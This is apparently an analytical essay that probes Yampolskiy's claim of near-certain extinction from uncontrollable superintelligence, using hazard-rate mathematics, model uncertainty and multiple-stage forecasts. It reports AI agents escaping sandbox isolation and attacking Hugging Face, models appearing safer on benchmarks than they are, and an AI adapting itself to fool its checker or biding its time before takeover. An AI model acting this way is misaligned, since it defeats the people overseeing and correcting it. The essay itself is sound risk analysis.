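A patent examiner can reject any perpetual motion machine without reading the application, because the law of conservation of energy rules out every design. That includes the typical design, so the next inventor's probability of success is near zero.

Rice's theorem shows that every safety checker gets some program wrong. A patent examiner could therefore reject any application for a universal safety checker without reading it, as he could for a perpetual motion machine. He couldn't reject an application for one particular safe AI this way, just as he couldn't have rejected the formally verified kernel seL4. Yampolskiy needs a law under which every superintelligence eventually escapes control, and no theorem in his survey establishes one.

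Yudkowsky warned against calling friendly AI "*theoretically impossible*", pointing out that the claim covers "*every possible* mind design", including human beings, some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer. Such people make it harder to believe that a general fact about minds rules out kindness, but they aren't a counterexample to Yampolskiy's thesis because they aren't superintelligent.

Yudkowsky also described two things an impossibility proof could show. One is that an AI can't modify itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable with a low total chance of failure. The other is that its programmers can't tie those goals to the results they want with a similarly low chance of failure. A proof of either would bear directly on likelihood, because it would rule out a small risk and not just a risk of zero. It still wouldn't establish a 99 percent chance of extinction, since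 the lowest achievable risk might be 5 percent or 50 percent. Yampolskiy quotes this specification too, but neither his proof about "Disobey!" nor Rice's theorem meets it.

### Adversaries, presumptions and informal evidence

Worst cases deserve more weight in AI than in most engineering. Bridge builders can use averages because the wind doesn't adapt to their designs, but a superintelligence trying to escape could study its checker and turn itself into exactly the kind of program that the checker gets wrong. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that researchers model safety as a game against an ideal adversary, against which a rare weakness is as bad as a common one.

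This is right about systems that are trying to deceive us, and it makes the theorems more relevant than they first seem. But it assumes that the AI is an adversary, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish. If developers had a 30 percent chance of building a system that wanted to defeat their checks, then even if it were certain to succeed, it would add at most 30 percentage points to the probability of disaster. Its success wouldn't be certain either, because if developers refused to run any system they couldn't verify, an adversary that made itself impossible to verify would stay switched off.

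Developers rely largely on tests instead of following that rule, and tests can mislead. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after researchers had trained them on texts about evaluation procedures. A model trained on such texts may therefore seem safer than it is. This finding is more useful for estimating the risk than another proof of undecidability, because it concerns the systems and checks that people actually use.

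Defenders of Yampolskiy can also say that nobody should presume an unverified superintelligence is safe. They would be right, but this is a rule about what companies may build, like the requirement that a drug company show its drug is safe. We can't infer from it how likely the product is to kill. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set an acceptable level of risk because they know they can't reach zero.

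The remaining defence is to concede that the theorems don't produce the number and to derive it from informal evidence instead. Yampolskiy partly does this. He presents the theorems as one part of a case that also includes expert judgement and past AI failures, and he says that even without a conclusive proof, one could make the "softer argument" that aligning a powerful AGI is difficult. He then quotes reasons for pessimism from Rob Bensinger of MIRI: researchers have solved the relevant subproblems slowly or not at all; some parts have to work on the first attempt, as with a space probe; and a powerful search tends to find whatever loopholes the designers left, as in cryptography.

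These reasons bear on likelihood, and together they could justify a high estimate, but they lack the certainty of a proof, and people who weigh them disagree widely. In his paper, Yampolskiy quotes Tobias Baumann, who puts the chance of successful alignment, in the narrow sense that AI systems share their operators' goals, at about 80 percent. He also quotes someone whose snap judgement gives humanity about a 1 percent chance of solving the problem within twenty years. Even this lower estimate implies a 99 percent chance of extinction only if AGI is certain to arrive before we solve the problem and certain to kill everyone when it does.

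## Whether yearly risks add up to near-certainty

Even a small risk of failure becomes large if people take it often enough, as in playing Russian roulette every day. Yampolskiy relies on this effect when he asks for zero bugs over a hundred years, and it is the most promising way to get from "no guarantee of safety" to a probability like 99 percent.

### What a constant risk comes to

The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not already happened. Suppose *h* is the same every year.

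1. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − h.
2. The chance of getting through the second year, after surviving the first, is also 1 − h, so the chance of surviving both is (1 − h)².
3. The chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T.
4. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those T years is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^T.

If the yearly risk h is above zero and never changes, the chance of a catastrophe within T years approaches 100 percent as T grows. The smaller h is, the longer this takes. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is only about 9.5 percent over a century and takes about 4,600 years to reach 99 percent.

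Solving the formula for the yearly hazard gives 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), where P is the total probability reached in T years. The table lists this hazard for a decade, the century Fridman asked about, and Landry's limit of 500 years.

| Total probability of catastrophe | Yearly hazard needed over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 2.3% | 0.46% |
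| 99% | 36.9% | 4.5% | 0.92% |
| 99.9% | 49.9% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 99.999999% | 84.2% | 16.8% | 3.6% |

Someone who gives extinction within a hundred years a probability of 99.999999 percent, and who thinks the risk is constant, believes that humanity faces a 16.8 percent risk each year (the last row for a century), about the same as the risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette. If nobody builds a superintelligence for the first fifty years, the yearly risk over the remaining fifty has to be higher to reach the same total. Even a total of only 99 percent would then require a risk of 8.8 percent a year.

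None of the impossibility theorems gives a value for the yearly hazard h. They are compatible with 20 percent and with zero. The thesis that every security system eventually fails doesn't give a value for h either. A system with a one in a million chance of failing each year eventually fails, after about a million years on average.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or roughly three billion billion decisions. If each has an independent chance of one in a billion billion of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 96 percent. It is hard to dispute that a system like this will make a mistake, but the probability of extinction depends on the chance that a single decision kills everyone. If that chance is about 1.5 in a billion billion, extinction within the century is 99 percent likely. If it is 460 times smaller,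 extinction is 1 percent likely. Nobody can measure per-decision chances this small, so knowing the number of decisions doesn't help us choose between 1 percent and 99 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a similar assumption to ordinary tasks. If a task consists of many steps, and an agent has the same independent chance of failing at each, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and 20-minute tasks about 80 percent of the time. Researchers can test these predictions by giving agents many tasks and counting the failures.

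A superintelligence's decisions about whether to kill us are probably not independent in this way, because they would all come from the same system with the same goals. If there is a 30 percent chance that developers give it lethal goals, and the goals never change, the risk is about 30 percent however many decisions it makes. Yampolskiy would reply that the goals do change, because the system learns and rewrites itself. That may be right, but then his argument depends on the rate at which harmless goals become lethal, which he doesn't give.

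### Why the hazard might fall

A risk can persist forever without making catastrophe certain. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the probability of surviving forever as e^(−X), where X is the hazard summed over all future time. Surviving forever is therefore possible if and only if X is finite.

For example, suppose the hazard is 10 percent in the first year and falls by a tenth each year, to 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on. In year t, counting from zero, it is 0.1 × 0.9^t. The hazard is always above zero, but the yearly hazards add up to 1, and multiplying the chances of surviving each year gives about a 36 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. The chance of catastrophe is about 49 percent in the first ten years, and all later years add only 15 percentage points. If the hazard stayed at 10 percent, humanity would have about one chance in 38,000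 of lasting a century.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, converts falling risks of this type into "years at risk", the number of years at the initial risk that would be equally dangerous. A very similar formula gives ten years at risk for a risk that starts at 10 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year. Surviving forever is then about as hard as surviving ten years at a constant 10 percent risk per year.

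Catastrophe can be certain eventually even if the yearly hazard keeps falling, provided it falls slowly enough. If the hazard is 10 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the hazards add up without limit, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. The total risk is about 41 percent after a century and 76 percent after a million years, but it doesn't reach 99 percent for about 50 billion billion years, by which time the stars will have burned out. Eubanks shows that a hazard falling only slightly faster than this leaves some chance of surviving forever. So "it will fail eventually" is weak support for a p(doom) even where it is true, and some risk every year isn't enough to make it true.

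Whether the hazard will fall is a separate question. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term existential security for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The post *What is existential security* collects his main passages on it from his book *The Precipice*. Ord thinks aiming for zero risk would be impossible and possibly counterproductive. He wants humanity to treat the total risk over its whole future as a budget and use it up slowly. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, we would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time our species has already survived. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90 percent.

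Ord gives two reasons why continually lowering the risk may be easier than it sounds. Some work, such as understanding the risks or building institutions to manage them, protects later centuries as well as this one, so a constant effort could keep lowering the risk. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent. *What is existential security* adds that the risk wouldn't have to keep falling if it became small enough. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1 percent.

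Ord writes about existential risks of every kind. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies a similar idea to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. The monthly risk of irreversibly losing control rises as AI models become more capable and falls as safety researchers learn more, and what they learn protects all later models. The paper's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies go through this period at full speed in 18 months.

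In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would have about 57 times the permitted hazard, which is close to 1 percent a month. Researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times, which would take at least 17.2 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety research. One policy that does the safety research first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even when that research is only about as productive as the policy requires.

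This is a large reduction, but it depends on how much protection a month of research provides, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured that. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that confining an AI "buys you time" without making it safe. In Gan's model, researchers can use that time to reduce the risk. If Yampolskiy is right that no research can ever make a superintelligence safe enough, the extra time only postpones the disaster.

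### Why it might rise

Yampolskiy expects the opposite trend, with the gap between AI capabilities and safety continuing to grow. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that ten times the computing power gives developers a better model, but ten times the money doesn't give a safety organisation ten times the safety. He said he could name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name equally important ones in safety, where a typical paper solves a toy problem and uncovers ten more.

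If he is right, even a small initial risk could be enough. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent in the first year and rises by 0.1 percentage points every year, reaching 10 percent after a century. The total probability of catastrophe over that century is about 99.5 percent. Halving both the initial risk and the yearly increase lowers it to about 92 percent. Someone who is sure that the risk will keep rising steadily can therefore expect catastrophe without thinking that superintelligence is very dangerous at first.

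*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also models rising hazards. In one version of its model, the hazard of extinction grows with the logarithm of consumption, so when AI makes consumption grow exponentially, the hazard rises by a constant amount each year, as in the example above. In another version, the hazard rises towards a fixed limit. Once near that limit, it behaves like a constant hazard, and a higher limit makes extinction near-certain sooner. Both versions assume a relationship between growth and danger rather than estimating it.

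Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider how a hazard that rises with new technology could later fall under a sensible government. As a society gets richer, it values additional consumption less and survival more, so it becomes willing to pay for safety. They admit that without such a policy response, it may seem naive to hope that technology will start to make us safer after a history of making us less safe. Their mechanism also requires that money can buy safety, which Yampolskiy denies for superintelligence.

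Eubanks describes making copies as another way to lower a risk. If somebody stores data on one drive, adds another every year, and replaces any that fail, the data has about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, even though each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in any year. But this works only if the drives fail independently. A constant yearly chance of losing every drive at once, however small, brings the probability of lasting forever back to zero. People could similarly protect themselves from asteroids by spreading out to other planets, but a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone could follow them, so the settlements would share their main risk.

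Whether yearly risks add up also depends on whether danger accumulates with time. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger one. State hazard grows the longer the model exists, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. If most of the danger is in the steps, as Yudkowsky's focus on the first critical attempt suggests, a hundred years without another step add very little risk, and the yearly formula is the wrong way to calculate the total.

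If most of the danger is in the state itself, limits that sound strict may be far too loose. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 26 percent over the 30 months that Gan's scenario allows for development. Over a century, it would add up to about 99.9994 percent. A safety standard that makes sense for a short transition would make extinction almost certain if it became permanent.

### When nobody knows the hazard

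Each calculation so far has used a single path for the hazard. People are unsure which path is right, and this uncertainty lowers the total by more than they might expect. Suppose a person gives 90 percent credence to a constant hazard of 20 percent a year and 10 percent credence to a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. Extinction within a century is practically certain under the first hazard and has a probability of about 1 percent under the second. Her overall probability is therefore 0.9 × 100 percent + 0.1 × 1 percent, or about 90 percent.

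Averaging the hazards first would be a mistake. Her average hazard is about 18 percent a year, which the formula turns into a probability of more than 99.9999997 percent, but this treats her doubt about which hazard is right as if the hazard were drawn afresh every year. If the hazard is really 0.01 percent, it is 0.01 percent in all hundred years, and the total risk is only about 1 percent. To reach 99 percent overall, she can give at most about 1 percent credence to hazards close to zero.

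Her estimate should also change as time passes. If humanity is still alive after ten years, her credence in the higher hazard should fall from 90 percent to about 49 percent, because only about 11 percent of worlds with that hazard would have lasted so long. After twenty years, it should fall to about 9 percent. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied the same effect in decisions about delayed rewards. People often behave as if the risk of losing a reward falls with the delay, which can be reasonable when they don't know the rate, even if the true rate is constant.

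The correct method, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains in its account of Sozou's work, is to weight each possible hazard by its probability of being the true one. If beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving for a time t is 1/(1 + kt). A mean hazard of 0.2 a year then gives about a 5 percent chance of surviving a century, whereas a known hazard of 0.2 gives about one chance in 500 million. To be 99.999999 percent sure of extinction within the century, a person with such beliefs would need a mean hazard of about a million a year, a rate at which humanity would last half a minute on average. Few people's beliefs will follow this distribution exactly, but any serious doubt about the hazard makes a probability as high as 99.999999 percent very hard to reach.

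Yampolskiy partly answers the argument from survival. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a superintelligence might wait a decade while it gathers resources and makes backups. If so, years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of a low hazard, since we would expect them either way. They would do little to lower a high estimate, but that doesn't justify the estimate in the first place.

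### Failures and lethal failures

Some failures to control AI have already happened and can be counted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research institute METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

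Human oversight also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The agents also reached systems belonging to other companies' customers. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach.

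Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he and his colleagues had published a prediction in 2012 that AI would escape any confinement, and that the incident showed their predictions were "spot on". He has a good claim to be right about escape, since the models did get out and people responded slowly. He also reasonably asked what other agents might be doing that nobody has noticed. The incident is a reason to be less confident that companies can easily confine their models.

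The incident shows that control can fail on a large scale, which is more than the theorems show, but it is much harder to get a failure rate from it. Seven hundred of 1,200 agents is about 58 percent, but the agents were in contact with each other, so their failures are closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones. We would also need to know how many similar tests ended without an escape. OpenAI was running the models under reduced safeguards, so the rate in normal use could be quite different.

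The yearly risk in Yampolskiy's argument has to be the risk of extinction, not just of a control failure. It is roughly the number of failures a year multiplied by the share of failures that kill everyone. Suppose control fails 1,000 times a year. If one failure in a million kills everyone, the risk of extinction over a century is about 9.5 percent. If one in 10,000 does, the risk is above 99.99 percent. The two cases would look the same for years, with thousands of failures and no extinction.

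Yampolskiy tries to fill this gap with his premise that damage grows with capability. This is plausible for the worst damage a system could do, but less plausible for the damage a typical failure would do. An airliner can kill far more people than a light aircraft, but it crashes much less often per hour of flight, and most of its malfunctions kill nobody.

The damage also depends on what a system is trying to do. The agents on the message board were trying to get past a hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner. That aim gave them a reason to break into computers but not to hurt anyone. A much more capable system with the same aim might break into many more computers, or it might treat people as obstacles. We can't predict which from the number of past escapes.

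A long record of harmless failures wouldn't show whether yearly risks add up to near-certainty. If 1,000 independent failures have all been harmless, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.3 percent of failures are lethal. At 1,000 failures a year, that is consistent with an average of anywhere from zero to about three lethal failures a year. The rule also assumes that future failures come from the same kind of system as past ones, which Yampolskiy denies. And the recorded number of failures that caused extinction will always be zero, because nobody would be left to record the first one. Near misses would be better evidence, especially if we knew how far each escaped agent got, what it was trying to do, and whether anything other than luck stopped it.

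## From loss of control to extinction

An AI that escapes control kills everyone only if it goes on to do so, and it can escape only if somebody has built it. The probability that humanity dies out this way is therefore a product:

P(extinction) = P(somebody builds a superintelligence) × P(nobody controls it, if somebody builds it) × P(all humans die, if nobody controls it)

The impossibility results concern only the middle factor, control. If they settle that question completely, so that the factor is exactly 1, a total of 99.999999 percent leaves a combined chance of one in 100 million that nobody ever builds a superintelligence or that some humans survive an uncontrolled one. If these two possibilities are equally likely, each has a chance of about one in 200 million. The table shows how quickly the total falls when either becomes a little more likely.

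| Chance that somebody builds a superintelligence | Chance that all humans die if nobody controls it | Probability of extinction if control is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9999995% | 99.9999995% | 99.999999% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |

A person with the beliefs in the last row can accept that control is impossible and still think that humanity will probably survive.

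The product leaves out some routes to extinction. The owner of a perfectly obedient superintelligence might order it to kill everyone, or a weaker AI might help terrorists make a pathogen. These routes add to the total, but they would bring it back up to 99.999999 percent only if they caused extinction in nearly every future in which nobody builds a superintelligence or people would otherwise survive one.

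### Whether anybody builds it

Yampolskiy usually makes his claim conditional on our building a superintelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that "the only way to win this game is not to play it", which assumes that we can choose not to build one. If his figure is conditional, it does not include the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence.

If the figure is unconditional, even a small chance of a lasting ban makes it too high. A 1 percent chance of a ban caps the probability of extinction from superintelligence at 99 percent, which is odds of 99 to 1 rather than about 100 million to 1. A chance of one in 10,000 caps it at 99.99 percent.

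In 2024 Yampolskiy thought a ban was unlikely. He told Fridman that developers should pause until they had certain safety capabilities, and that if he was right that they could never have them, the pause would become a permanent ban. But he didn't expect people to listen. He pointed out that a pause in one country leaves the others free to continue, and that if desktop computers become powerful enough, "any kid in the garage" could train a dangerous model. He called much of the proposed regulation "security theater", though he supported it because red tape slows companies down. These are good reasons to think that a lasting ban is unlikely, but they are far from enough to justify a probability of one in 100 million.

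How long a ban has to last depends on the deadline in the forecast. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, long enough to refute a forecast of extinction within a hundred years. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 23,000. Someone who predicts extinction "eventually" can therefore dismiss bans much more readily than someone who predicts it this century.

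Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways that decision-makers might agree on a ban. They might be convinced by argument, as people were about slavery, or AI systems might persuade them, or accidents might frighten them. Small accidents are likely but probably wouldn't lead to a ban, while an accident big enough to cause one is less likely. So if a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, it may also prevent a ban, and a stronger AI that can bypass the system may kill everyone in 2040.

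Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, is less confident that accidents would help. He thinks that after an attack with an AI-made bioweapon, governments would more likely shut down civilian research and then race each other to build superintelligence.

Harms nevertheless says that a global ban is MIRI's greatest hope, and he objects to people who lower their p(doom) because we might stop in time. He is right that such a number is a bad guide to whether we should stop. If p(doom) was low only because forecasters expected a ban, a government that refused to ban superintelligence because of that low number would remove the reason it was low. A decision about a ban should depend on the conditional probability of doom if somebody builds superintelligence. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of an existential catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without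 any breakthrough in alignment, but adds that Yudkowsky doesn't stand behind that number.

### What an uncontrolled superintelligence would do

If Yampolskiy's figure is conditional and control is impossible, the probability of extinction depends only on what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to us. Von Wendt and Ellen, in their summary of his control paper, repeat his remark that losing control doesn't necessarily mean existential risk. In interviews he lists mass suffering, loss of purpose and life in a zoo as possible outcomes alongside extinction.

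All three of those futures require living people. In Yampolskiy's example of mass suffering, a malevolent person cures ageing to torture everyone for as long as possible. If the probability of extinction once control is lost is 99.999999 percent, all such futures together have at most a one in 100 million chance. Yampolskiy treats them as serious possibilities, so he probably doesn't believe they are that unlikely.

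Other outcomes Yampolskiy describes are hard to classify. One proposal for aligning a superintelligence is to have it carry out the wishes we would have if we were wiser and better informed. According to von Wendt and Ellen, Yampolskiy objects that the superintelligence would have to replace or rewire us to fit those wishes, so that modern people "will cease to exist". He thinks it likely that humanity would end up adjusted to the machine's values. If billions of people lived on with altered minds, that might be a terrible loss, but not all humans would have died. He also suggests that the altered people might come to believe that having children is wrong, in which case humanity would die out.

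Yampolskiy's near certainty about what a superintelligence will do also seems to conflict with his argument that nobody can predict it. When Fridman asked how it might kill us, Yampolskiy replied that he could only describe how he would do it. He said that squirrels planning to kill humans would never consider the methods humans could come up with. He also said that a much smarter system might bring about outcomes "for reasons we cannot comprehend". If we can't comprehend its reasons, we can hardly put the chance that it has a reason to keep some people alive as low as one in 100 million.

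This isn't a contradiction, because a chess player can foresee losing to a much stronger program without foreseeing its moves. But he knows the program's goal is to win, and we don't know what goal a superintelligence will have. Near-certainty is reasonable only if almost every goal it might have leads to extinction.

Yampolskiy's defenders can reply that almost every goal does. People need breathable air, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. A system that rebuilt the Earth for some purpose of its own would probably destroy at least one of these, even if it weren't trying to harm us. We also wouldn't know its purpose, so we would have no grounds to expect that it includes us. When Fridman suggested that humans could stay around like the appendix in the body, Yampolskiy answered that we would be wasting energy by being there. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems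 run on computers that consume a lot of physical resources, so they would compete with us for those resources and for control.

This is a good argument that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but it needs at least four more premises to show that extinction is nearly certain.

- **The system wants a great deal.** An AI that wants to prove one theorem and then stop has no use for the whole planet. Harms, whose own research is partly about building unambitious AI, expects companies to train their systems to be as effective as possible, and he thinks that effectiveness will turn into ambition.
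- **It gives human survival almost no weight.** The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a system that could use the rest of the solar system could spare us at very little cost. It would need some reason to pay even that. But developers don't pick goals at random, and a botched attempt to make an AI care about people might still leave it with some concern for us.
- **It has no other reason to keep anyone alive.** It might be curious about us, or unsure whether it will need us later. Fridman said that he could watch ants for a long time and that an alien civilization might like to watch humans. Yampolskiy doubts that we would have anything to contribute to a superintelligence.
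- **It can kill every last person.** A philosophy blogger, to whose review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Harms replies, gives a 20 percent chance that it couldn't. The necessary experiments might be too conspicuous, or there might be no cheap technology that kills everyone. Harms answers that an AI could copy itself almost instantly, earn money, gain access to laboratories and use robots with guns. It could also offer people pleasures that they prefer to sex and wait for humanity to die out, although this could take generations.

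All four premises are plausible, but someone might give each a probability of 90 percent, given the ones before it, and the probability of extinction after a loss of control would then be about 66 percent. Saying that "most" goals are lethal is also too vague to support near-certainty. If 99 percent of the goals that developers might accidentally produce are lethal, and each is equally likely, there is a 1 percent chance of survival. A figure of 99.999999 percent would require that no more than one in 100 million of these goals leave anybody alive, and nobody knows how to count goals that precisely.

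Yampolskiy also appeals to history, telling Fridman that whenever a technologically advanced civilization visited a more primitive one, the result was genocide, "every single time". This is an exaggeration, and even the worst conquests rarely killed everyone. The Aztecs lost their empire, and most of the population of central Mexico died within a century of the Spanish invasion, but more than a million people still speak the Aztecs' language. The conquerors often wanted labour and trade, which a superintelligence might not, so the comparison may understate the danger. But the history is better evidence for loss of control and mass death than for extinction.

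### Four chances to survive

Cappelen and colleagues argue that none of humanity's four chances to survive is very reliable. In their model, doom occurs only if all four fail.

- *The science proves too hard.* This has to remain true for thousands of years. It also has to rule out more than superintelligence, since millions of human-level AI systems running the economy and the weapons might be enough to destroy us.
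- *The world bans the research.* AI development is a race in which the winner takes most of the benefits and everyone shares the risk, so a developer that stops leaves its rivals to go on creating the danger.
- *Powerful AI systems have no wish to destroy us.* They needn't be kind. It would be enough if they cared only about mathematics or left for space. But a company whose AI flew away would build another one, and would keep going until it had one that it could exploit.
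- *People detect and disable the dangerous systems.* Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. AI could help to improve the safeguards, but there would still be periods when a new capability had outrun them.

Yampolskiy's theorems mainly challenge our ability to detect and disable dangerous systems. An uncontrolled system might still happen not to have the goal of destroying us, which is all the paper means by alignment. We can therefore estimate how much an impossibility proof would add by setting the chance that detection works to zero for each of the paper's imaginary forecasters.

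| Forecaster | Doom in the paper | Doom if detecting and disabling always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| "Alignment fan" | 21.6% | 36% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 47.9% | 53.2% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The strong optimist's estimate rises tenfold, but only to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who gives each chance of survival 10 percent, barely changes her estimate because she never expected detection to work. For the probability of doom to reach 99 percent, the four chances of survival, if equal, would each have to be about 0.25 percent. For it to reach 99.999999 percent, each would have to be about one in 400 million.

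These forecasters are only illustrations, as nobody has measured any of the inputs. Cappelen and colleagues draw a much more modest conclusion, that the probability of doom is significant, for example at least 5 percent. Someone who is 80 percent sure that the science or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI must also think we would have more than a 75 percent chance of surviving such AI to keep the total below 5 percent. This challenges people who dismiss the risk, but it does not support probabilities near 100 percent. The probability of extinction would be lower than that of doom, because the paper's definition of doom also includes a future in which people live on without any meaningful choices.

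The paper also shows that modest uncertainty about each chance of survival produces a wide range of probabilities for doom. A "hesitant pessimist" puts each chance of survival between 5 and 25 percent. The paper gives the resulting probability of doom as roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower end should be about 32 percent (0.75 to the fourth power).

### The 2.6 percent estimate and the multiple-stage objection

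The blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book used a similar method and got a much lower number. Harms sets out his five stages, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have failed to save us:

1. There is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds AI systems that could decide to seize power.
2. If somebody does, there is a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough.
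3. If it doesn't, there is a 70 percent chance that researchers find other methods that work and that developers use them.
4. If they don't, there is a 60 percent chance that people catch the systems doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them.
5. If they don't, there is a 20 percent chance that AI is unable to defeat humanity.

The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. This covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but not catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. The blogger gives those another 8 percent. He considers himself an optimist, but he thinks even a 2.6 percent risk is insane and the world should do far more to prevent it.

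Harms accuses him of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on a 50 percent chance of getting through each of six stages. Trump won it. Harms quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to make three mistakes. They don't revise their beliefs enough after supposing that a stage has gone a certain way, they forget that an event can happen by other routes, and they give every stage a middling probability, so that a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

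Failing to update one's beliefs enough can cause a large error. Suppose a person thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of five safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Each safeguard's overall chance of failing is then 50 percent, and multiplying the five chances together gives about a 3 percent chance that all of them fail. The correct answer is about 30 percent, because once one safeguard has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that the next one fails rises to 82 percent.

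The blogger knew of this objection and replied that he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. Harms doesn't think he really did. The blogger's reasons to expect that researchers will find other methods include steering the AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which the calculation at that point assumes has already failed. Harms also asks why these are separate stages at all. Two successive 70 percent chances of solving alignment amount to a single 91 percent chance, which sounds like a much bolder claim.

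He also thinks a ban after a frightening incident belongs with the futures in which we don't build superintelligence, since the book's claim is about what happens if we do. If people build powerful AI and never ban it, the blogger's other numbers give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent. Harms considers a conditional estimate below 5 percent overconfident or uninformed, and this one is above that threshold.

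The multiple-stage objection can correct an estimate that is too low, but only up to a limit. However closely the safeguards depend on each other, the chance that all of them fail can't be higher than the chance that any particular one fails. The blogger thinks there is only a 27 percent chance that somebody builds powerful AI and ordinary training fails to make it safe, so accounting better for the dependence between stages can't raise his 2.6 percent estimate above that. To justify a higher estimate, Harms has to show that ordinary training is less reliable than the blogger thinks, or that there are other routes to disaster.

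He argues for both. He says that training on human approval teaches an AI to please the people who judge it, so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery. He thinks today's systems look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. The slavery example shows that an AI can learn terrible values from its trainers, but such an AI wouldn't necessarily want its trainers dead, and human survival requires much less of an AI than good values. The other routes he mentions are a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage even though most systems are safe, and a gradual loss of human power as people fail to keep up with machines. These could add a lot to the 2.6 percent, but he doesn't estimate how much.

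Multiplying stages can also raise an estimate of extinction risk, if the stages are steps that humanity has to survive. Harms gives the example of someone who guesses, without thinking about any particular year, that we have a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Her guess implies a 63 percent chance that it kills everyone in that time. Yampolskiy's argument about a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a century has the same structure, with each decision as a stage.

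## What confidence above 99 percent requires

Suppose someone checks every step of the argument from the limits of control to human extinction and finds no mistake. She concludes that extinction is certain if the argument is sound. Her probability of extinction should still be below 100 percent, because people often miss mistakes, and it should be lower the more likely she is to have missed one.

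### The chance that the argument is wrong

Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind a probability is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking it into account. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

An expert who calculates a risk provides only P(X given A), the probability of the catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in very small risks, and their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's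 figure. They point out that doubt about an argument lowers a very high probability just as it raises a very low one.

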